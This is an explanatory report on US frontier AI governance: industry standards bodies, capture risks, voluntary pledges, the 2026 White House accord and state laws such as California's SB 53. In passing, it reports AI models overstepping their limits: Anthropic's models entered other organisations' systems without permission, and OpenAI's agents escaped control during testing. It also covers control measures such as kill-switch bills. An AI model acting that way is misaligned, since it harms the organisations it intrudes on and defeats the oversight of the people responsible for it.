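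The group was also discussing possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Beth Barnes, the head of the testing organisation METR, was a possible scientific adviser. Nobody had yet approached some of these people. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

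This account comes from unnamed sources, and the plan may have changed since. If the sources are right, the companies have kept FINRA's industry funding but dropped the SEC's oversight, which was the main reason to trust a body funded by the firms it judges. The proposed body looks more like a larger Frontier Model Forum with standards for auditors added.

### The capture argument

"Regulatory capture" occurs when companies gain control of the regulator that oversees them and use it for their own ends. The argument against developer-run bodies starts from the premise that the people who know the most will write the rules, and there is good evidence for that premise. Nguyen and her colleagues, including Tabassi, NIST's former chief AI adviser, write that expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies. Hassabis expected the developers to help design the first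 tests.

The next premise is that these people will write rules that favour companies able to afford them. They could do so without bad faith, since engineers tend to regard their own employer's methods as normal good practice. The rules would favour larger companies partly because of fixed costs. If a review costs $10 million per model, a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on the review, while Tarn, with revenue of $100 million, would spend 10 per cent. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, made this complaint about legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objecting to "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026, a repost of an Axios article).

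Hassabis's exemption partly addresses this, since Tarn would pay nothing while its models stayed below the thresholds. It would start paying once its models could compete with those of the companies that had set the thresholds.

When developers run the standards body themselves, rivals can lose sales or leave the market, which leaves customers with less choice. The public can also suffer if the companies write rules so weak that they never have to delay a release. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated.

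These two complaints call for opposite remedies, though people often confuse them. Rules that are too hard on small companies may need to be relaxed, while rules that are too easy on large ones need to be tightened. A rule can also be good even if it is costly. The public might want both Tarn and Google to spend a month testing whether their models help with biological weapons, even though this would hurt Tarn more.

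Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, made the best-known recent version of the argument. On 13 September 2026 he accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate". Gomez has a commercial interest too, because Cohere competes with these companies. But his complaint is about procedure, and it would be fair even if the three companies wrote excellent rules, because no known part of their plan gives Cohere a vote or a right of appeal.

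Amodei had given critics another reason for suspicion the day before by asking for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like "moat digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) grants that Amodei's concern might be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

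So far this is mostly a prediction, because the new authority has published no rules. Two US Supreme Court cases show how companies have misused older standards bodies.

### Hydrolevel: an official answer from a competitor

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted by the time of the case. The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A smaller company, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer.

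John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off could have a time delay. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the answer himself. The rules let him answer without consulting the subcommittee if the answer was "unofficial", but it went out on ASME's letterhead. In it, he suggested that a device with a delay might be unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the answer to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

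Hydrolevel found out and complained. James, who by then chaired the subcommittee, stayed out of its discussion of the complaint but helped draft a key sentence of the reply.

ASME had a respected code and a large membership, but it let one person answer a question in its name without checking who had asked or why. Requiring a second, disinterested engineer to approve each answer might have prevented the misuse. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that ASME was liable under antitrust law because its officials had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. The majority reasoned that a standards body facing damages would take more care to stop such conduct.

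### Allied Tube: a meeting packed with new members

The second case concerned the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association writes and many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings, and a company called Indian Head wanted it to allow plastic conduit as well. An expert panel of the association agreed. The proposal then needed a majority at the annual meeting, where any member could vote, and almost anyone could join by paying a fee.

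Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied's recruits included employees from divisions that sold no electrical products, and a sales director's wife. The companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and travel, and their organisers directed the recruits by walkie-talkie. Members rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had got round the rules but had not broken them.

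The association had an open vote and an appeal, but did not limit any one interest's share of the final ballot. Without its recruits, the steel side would have lost easily. When Indian Head sued, Allied argued that antitrust law does not forbid companies to lobby, and that it had in effect been lobbying governments because so many adopted the code. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2 in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). It held that a company that has an economic interest in a private association's standard and helps decide it does not get the protection it would have when petitioning a legislature.

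Both cases support the capture argument's claim that companies will use a standards body against a rival when the procedure lets them. They don't show how often this happens, because standards that nobody disputes never reach a court. The code mattered to customers in both cases largely because governments had adopted it. The companies' AI authority would therefore have less power to harm a rival at first, and much more if its tests became compulsory.

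The rulings also give developers a reason to police their own standards body, because the body could owe damages for what its officials do. A broad antitrust waiver would remove that reason. Even without a waiver, courts would act too slowly for an AI developer that a biased test kept off the market. The Hydrolevel ruling came eleven years after the letter, and the Indian Head ruling came eight years after the vote.

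### What the defenders reply

Defenders overstate their case when they say that only the developers know enough to write the standards. OpenAI credits NIST's AI centre and its British counterpart with tests that led to concrete improvements in its systems, so people outside the companies can do some of the work. Outsiders do depend on developers for access to unreleased models and for knowledge of how they were trained, but a developer can supply that knowledge without having a vote, as companies already do for NIST.

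A better reply is that good rules and government supervision can limit capture. FINRA requires governors who represent the public to outnumber those from industry, though Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq market who were keeping their profit margins wide. The SEC found that those dealers had too much influence in the association, which agreed to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. The SEC's supervision had not prevented capture, but it gave the SEC the power to correct it, and the companies' AI authority would have no such supervisor.

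Nguyen and colleagues would go further than FINRA by splitting the work. People paid entirely from non-industry money would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would run the tests. Developers would promise money and model access in a single commitment lasting several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This would answer most of the capture argument, because no developer would pay the people who write its rules. The difficulty is finding the non-industry money, since Hassabis wanted industry funding because the work is expensive.

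Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work*, argued for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator controlled by the White House. A president who supervised the tests could use them to favour a friendly company or punish a critic, and small developers would be no better off than under a cartel.

The last reply is that developers would ignore a body that excluded them. According to Nguyen and colleagues, each company now decides for each release whether to give outside testers access, which it grants under a confidentiality agreement. A body that the companies distrusted might get no models to test. Hassabis also hoped that being tested would become a mark of prestige, which could happen only if the leading companies took part.

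But the same reasoning counts against a body founded by three companies. Meta opposed the idea, and TechCentral notes that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. If Meta and the Chinese developers ignore the standards, companies that follow them will lose time to competitors and have a reason to stop following them. Amodei seems to accept this. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he set out principles for legislation, and the Axios article quotes his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

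## What "voluntary" means in pledges, testing agreements and the 2026 accord

Amodei's case for a law assumes that developers are free to ignore everything they have agreed to so far. Officials and companies call all of it voluntary, but the word can mean three different things.

Suppose an official asks Tarn, the fictional developer, to let the government test its next model. Tarn has no legal duty to agree if no statute, regulation or contract requires it. It faces no penalty if the government would not respond to a refusal by taking away something such as a contract or an export licence. It is under no pressure if nobody with power over it has given it reason to expect worse treatment or a stricter law after refusing.

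NIST's draft on misuse risk is voluntary in all three senses, since Tarn could ignore it without consequence. A government tender open only to companies with a safety framework does not require Tarn to bid, but Tarn loses the sale if it refuses to write a framework. If a senator offers to drop her bill once the large developers sign a pledge, Tarn would face no penalty today for refusing but would have an obvious reason to sign.

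All of this concerns the decision to join. Breaking a promise is a separate matter, because a false public statement can be unlawful even if it was made voluntarily.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made public commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023, three months before Biden's order. Eight more joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. Apple followed in July 2024.

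The companies made eight promises:

- to have insiders and outsiders test models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
- to share information about risks with governments and each other;
- to protect unreleased model weights;
- to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
- to publish what their models can and cannot do;
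- to do research on AI's risks to society;
- to build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than those already on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. If Tarn had signed and its next model had only matched GPT-4, the promises would not have committed Tarn to red-teaming it.

The White House said the companies would begin immediately, but it set no dates and appointed nobody to check compliance. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on much the same issues came into force. When they signed, the White House announced that it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation.

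The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024 had a wider membership and one firm deadline. Sixteen companies made them at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, and four more joined later. The first sixteen included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

Each company that signed in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They had to write down these thresholds in advance, which NIST's second draft does not ask for, but each company chose its own.

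In February 2025 anyone could check whether a company had published a framework, but it is harder to check whether the company followed it. The companies promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. They also promised to share more detail with trusted bodies, including their home governments, but no government took responsibility for inspecting them.

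### The testing agreements

Under the testing agreements, unlike the pledges, government staff examine the models. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as NIST's AI centre was then called, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. Musk's company xAI had also signed one by March 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025).

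In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions and Trump's AI Action Plan, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports.

These agreements are memoranda of understanding, which normally record what the two sides intend to do without creating a duty that a court would enforce. The tests have no common deadline because they depend on when a developer has a new model. A bad result does not stop a release.

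The companies had more reason to accept voluntary testing in May 2026 than in 2024, because the alternative might now be compulsory testing. The new agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering "pre-clearance" of new models, meaning government approval before release.

### Executive Order 14409

The order that followed was milder than those reports had suggested. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, according to The Washington Times (2026). The signed order gave the government a voluntary preview of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The lobbying firm BGR called the revised order "a minor win for the tech industry" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), but added that the industry still feared the system would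 become mandatory.

Section 3 of the order gave a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures how good a model is at cyber tasks, and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting three other officials.

The other job was to design a voluntary framework by 1 August 2026. According to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework lets developers ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it, and help choose those partners.

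Suppose Tarn's new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Tarn asks whether the model is covered, and the NSA decides that it is. Tarn could then give access to the government on 1 March and to its trusted partners, perhaps a bank and a power company, on 31 March. The 30 days end when the partners get access, so customers might have to wait longer.

Tarn might not know beforehand whether its model would qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the criteria are classified and will not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standard-setting. By contrast, anyone could read NIST's drafts on misuse.

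The tests are also narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Trump's order treats AI as a strategic asset and as a new way to attack computer systems. A large general-purpose model that was excellent at designing nerve agents and poor at hacking could have met Biden's definition, but Trump's order would not cover it.

Section 3(c) addresses legal duty by stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the order, repeats the point. But the clause only limits how officials can interpret section 3, and does not affect the powers they already had under other laws.

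### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the 2023 commitments, were not among them. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

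The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
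4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The language about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own.

Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the external auditor is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", which means checking the company against its own intentions. If Tarn designed a filter to block half of all dangerous requests and it did, the filter would pass. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord does not require thresholds or describe a situation in which a company must hold a model back.

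The accord originally had no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and on 3 December it met representatives of the six companies to set some. CNA carried a Reuters report of the White House's statement, which gives these milestones:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
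| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards" for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft" to an accord it still describes as nonbinding. The dates help because they make it easier to tell when a promise has been broken. But the board meeting is only an aim, and the companies have to announce only their process for internal controls. Going by the White House's statement, a company could hire its auditor without publicly naming it.

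The order of the dates is also awkward, because the auditors are due to be in place a month before the minimum standards exist. An auditor could use January to learn how the company works but would have no agreed minimum to compare it with.

### Who writes the minimum standards

The companies write the standards. The White House calls them "internal" and names no outside author. Under the accord, the signatories will also meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the six could agree on a common text or each write its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

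Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which might supply a common text. But it might not exist by 31 January, and the other three signatories are not among its founders. The companies could also borrow from NIST's October 2026 incident practices, but the White House does not ask them to in its statement.

These texts would not be consensus standards, whoever drafts them, because outsiders have no right to take part or appeal. They may not be standards in the strict sense either, because the companies have not promised to publish them.

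### The pressure behind the form

The federal government is a large customer of AI developers and controls what they can export, so even without an AI safety law, it can hurt a company. It did so to Anthropic twice in 2026.

In one contract dispute, the Pentagon wanted terms that allowed "any lawful use" of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic insisted on keeping its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", although a federal court later blocked the designation, according to an account from Fudan University. The government penalised Anthropic for refusing to drop its own limits, not for refusing a safety standard, so the pressure was towards fewer restrictions.

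In the other case, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, even though Anthropic already had a testing agreement. On 18 June, little more than two weeks after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) mentioned the letter that had imposed the controls.

The two cases show that the government is able and willing to punish an AI company over a disagreement, but neither shows it punishing a developer for staying out of a voluntary safety scheme. A lawyer at Tarn would probably advise the company not to be the only developer missing from a ceremony with the president, though no official is known to have threatened anyone who stayed away. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, and the government is not known to have penalised either for it.

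Congress is the other source of pressure. On 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped control during testing, members introduced two bills. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt AI models. The other, from a bipartisan group of six House members, would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

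The accord came about ten weeks later and also includes independent audits, but without government accreditation. The companies may have hoped to make the audit bill look unnecessary, but the timing is weak evidence for this because the incidents also gave them a reason to act. Trump had resisted new rules on AI safety, so a bill would have been hard to pass. The accord says it "may make sense" to codify its steps in law later.

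### Why companies might join anyway

Developers also have their own reasons to want shared rules. A common test is cheaper than a different one for every state or customer. A safety practice that takes time hurts a company less if its competitors adopt it too. An outside check can also reassure buyers, and Zuckerberg made a similar point when he signed the accord, saying the commitments should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended.

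Some companies asked for shared rules before the pressure of 2026. In March 2025, while the administration was collecting views for its AI Action Plan, Google called for standard protocols for the national security risks of the most capable models and suggested that NIST lead voluntary evaluations. Anthropic went further and wanted testing to be mandatory for developers when there was evidence of critical national security risks. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* describes both submissions.

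Google also wanted federal rules to override state laws on frontier models. So a shared standard appeals partly because it could replace several stricter ones. A company with that aim joins freely, but it does so because it expects some kind of regulation.

The companies' conduct towards NIST's AI centre is better evidence of a genuine interest. In early 2025 the centre was expecting cuts from Musk's government cost-cutting team, and Axios credited its survival partly to general support in the technology industry. In June 2026, when the White House was restricting the centre, OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the centre's power and called for it to have more resources. A company that cooperated only under pressure would have had no reason to do this.

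OpenAI may still have been choosing between testers. The new order gave the NSA the lead on cyber evaluations, and analysts thought companies might worry that security officials would slow their releases. A civilian office that already knew the company and could not stop a release was an easier partner. If so, OpenAI did want government testing, but its preference for this tester depended on what might replace it.

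Self-interest therefore explains why developers support testing and common rules in general. Pressure better explains the timing, since the May 2026 agreements and the accord both followed talk of stricter measures. The two are hard to separate because one benefit of a voluntary rule to developers is that it may prevent a compulsory one.

| Instrument | Legal duty to join | Penalty for refusing | Pressure to accept |
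|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | None | Some: the White House was preparing an order and seeking legislation |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None | None | Little beyond the expectations of the host governments |
| Testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | None | None known | More in 2026, when officials were considering pre-clearance |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | None; the order rules out licensing | None in the order | Considerable: the government used other powers against Anthropic the same month |
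| White House accord, 2026 | None | None announced | Some: the president's request and two bills in Congress |

Unlike a penalty, pressure can disappear while the promise stays the same. If Congress dropped the audit bill and the president lost interest, the accord's text would not change, but a company would have less reason to keep paying for an auditor. Ropes & Gray expects the pressure to grow instead, because voluntary frameworks that many companies join tend to become the level of care that others expect. That depends on someone noticing who has joined and what they do.

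### The halt in published assessments

NIST's AI centre used to publish its assessments of some models, which gave outsiders first-hand test results from a source that did not work for the developer. About a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing assessments while the government implemented the order. This is according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House also had the centre take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

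By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026. The article said the centre had still not resumed publication. The halt may not have been complete, since the centre's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released only on 16 June. The centre also kept issuing guidance, such as a draft on uplift studies in late November.

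The centre continued to test models internally and share its findings with other agencies. Officials may therefore know as much as before, while the public has to rely more on what developers publish about themselves. If Tarn claimed that its new model gave novices little help with a dangerous task, a journalist could no longer expect to have a government report to check that against.

A detailed report on how a model breaks into computer systems or helps with biological weapons could help attackers, which is a reason to keep some results secret. But the centre could leave out those details and still publish whether a developer's safeguards worked, much as NIST advises developers to do in their own transparency reports.

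The accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so they will not fill the gap unless the companies let them publish. The Associated Press points out that developers can limit their independent evaluators' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing still has if the largest companies set up their own evaluations and also hire outsiders. One answer is that a government tester does not depend on the developer for its income.

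The centre was in a poor position to play that role. Its annual budget was $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and it had no permanent director. A former Anthropic researcher was appointed director in April, but White House officials asked him to resign within days, and his successor left after a few months. Former officials told the Associated Press that the staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics feared that officials would alter or suppress its findings.

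The halt also removes a reason to volunteer. A developer whose model did well in a published government test could show customers the result, and one that refused testing would have to explain why it had none. When the government keeps the results to itself, customers cannot tell these developers apart.

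## How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

A developer that ignores NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk breaks no law. It can still face legal consequences for not following a safety practice if a statute requires companies to keep their published promises, if a court treats the practice as evidence of reasonable care, or if a customer's contract requires it.

The fictional developer Tarn would face different consequences under each of these routes. Suppose it has grown to $1 billion in yearly revenue. It trained its latest model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its published safety framework promises an uplift study with novices before every release. A rival then announces a launch date, so Tarn skips the study and releases the model in the United States and Europe on 1 March 2027.

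### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety law. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons, a cyberattack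 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights. The first topic listed is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". SB 53 does not define these terms. ISO/IEC 42001 is plainly an international standard, but lawyers could argue about whether NIST's unfinished draft on misuse qualifies.

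A developer can probably address this topic by explaining that it considered a standard and decided not to use it. But if Tarn writes in its framework that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, that statement makes the standard binding, because complying with the framework then includes complying with the standard.

Only California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for penalties under SB 53, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Tarn failed to comply with its framework by skipping the study, and SB 53 makes that failure hard to hide. On release, Tarn must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the steps it took under the framework. Admitting that it skipped the study would give the Attorney General evidence of the violation, while implying that it ran the study would be a false statement and therefore a separate violation.

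The two violations would cost Tarn at most $2 million, or 0.2 per cent of its yearly revenue. Tarn earns about $83 million a month, so losing even 3 per cent of a month's sales to a month's delay would cost it more than the penalty. A company that looked only at the money might well skip the study. The lawsuit and the publicity could deter it more than the penalty.

If Tarn still had revenue of $100 million, it would have no legal duty to write or follow a framework. SB 53 also forbids smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalties apply only to large developers.

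Even a large developer can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Tarn could have removed the uplift study in February and lawfully released the model in March. It might even argue that it could make the change the day before the release and publish it four weeks later, although a court could decide that the version on the website still applied. SB 53 therefore holds Tarn to its current framework and requires it to justify material changes, but does not stop it from weakening the framework before a release.

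SB 53 also provides a way for guidance on incident reporting to become binding. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal "law, regulation, or guidance document" whose reporting standards are at least equivalent to the state's. A developer that opts in can meet the state's reporting rules by following the federal document, but departing from it violates SB 53. The incident practices that NIST and two other agencies issued in October 2026 might qualify, but only if they require reports at least as quickly as California does, which is within 15 days for most critical incidents and 24 hours for an imminent danger to life.

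SB 53 has already led to one public accusation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the two disagreed about what the framework's wording meant. No penalty appears to have followed.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that that version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will then have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, in the words of the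 law firm Davis Polk (2026).

The final version of New York's law is close to California's. It uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) also includes a rulemaking section that lets officials add requirements without a new statute. Tarn's release in March 2027 would break both states' laws.

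Illinois goes further in checking compliance. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, but they need not follow a framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028. Tarn could therefore skip its study in March 2027 without breaking Illinois's framework rule, as long as it did not lie about doing so.

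Each year from 2028, an auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, so Tarn would struggle to conceal a missing study. Tarn would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the White House accord, by contrast, auditors report to the company's own board committee.

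Illinois's maximum penalties are the same as New York's. People harmed by a violation can't sue under the act, though they keep any rights they have under other laws.

### California's rules for auditors

California has no audit requirement for frontier developers. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed that requirement. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom instead signed two bills about auditors.

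SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary, and no developer has to hire one of these organisations. The office says the framework takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for recognition.

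The bill has a modest effect on lawsuits. In the text reproduced by GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case claiming that an AI system caused harm. If Tarn had passed such an audit, it could show the result to a jury, but the jury could still find Tarn liable. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier, stronger version that would have created a state commission to publish both minimum and advanced standards. The final text omits the commission.

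The other bill, AB 1405, gives the same agency until 1 January 2029 to open a public registry of AI auditors. From that date, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), unregistered auditors may not carry out audits needed to comply with state law. Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest, and the agency can remove those who break the rules. California will therefore regulate AI auditors before it requires any frontier developer to hire one.

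### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, Trump then told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules and are therefore already pre-empted.

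None of these steps repealed a state law, because neither a president nor an agency can do so by announcement. A court would have to find a conflict with valid federal law, or Congress would have to pass a statute.

In June 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a bipartisan House proposal for such a statute. The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). These are the main subjects of the three state laws on frontier developers, but the word "new" could be read as exempting laws already in force.

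On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let states keep stricter rules than the federal ones. Three days later the National Governors Association accepted federal oversight of national and international risks but asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). At a debate in December the head of an industry association wanted one consistent national standard, while Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

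Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). For now the state laws apply to Tarn. If Congress set a federal minimum that states could exceed, Illinois could probably keep its audits even if the federal law required less.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

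A safe harbour protects a company that follows a named standard, usually by giving it a defence in court. The standard stays voluntary, but companies have more reason to follow it.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile (AI 600-1) or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. It can also have a defence if it discovers the violation through red-teaming.

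Texas does not require Tarn to test its model, so Tarn broke no rule there by skipping the study. Even if the Attorney General accused Tarn of something on the banned list, he would have to prove intent, which is hard with a general-purpose model. A safe harbour attracts companies only if staying outside it is risky, and the liability here is so narrow that the defence gives Tarn little reason to follow AI 600-1.

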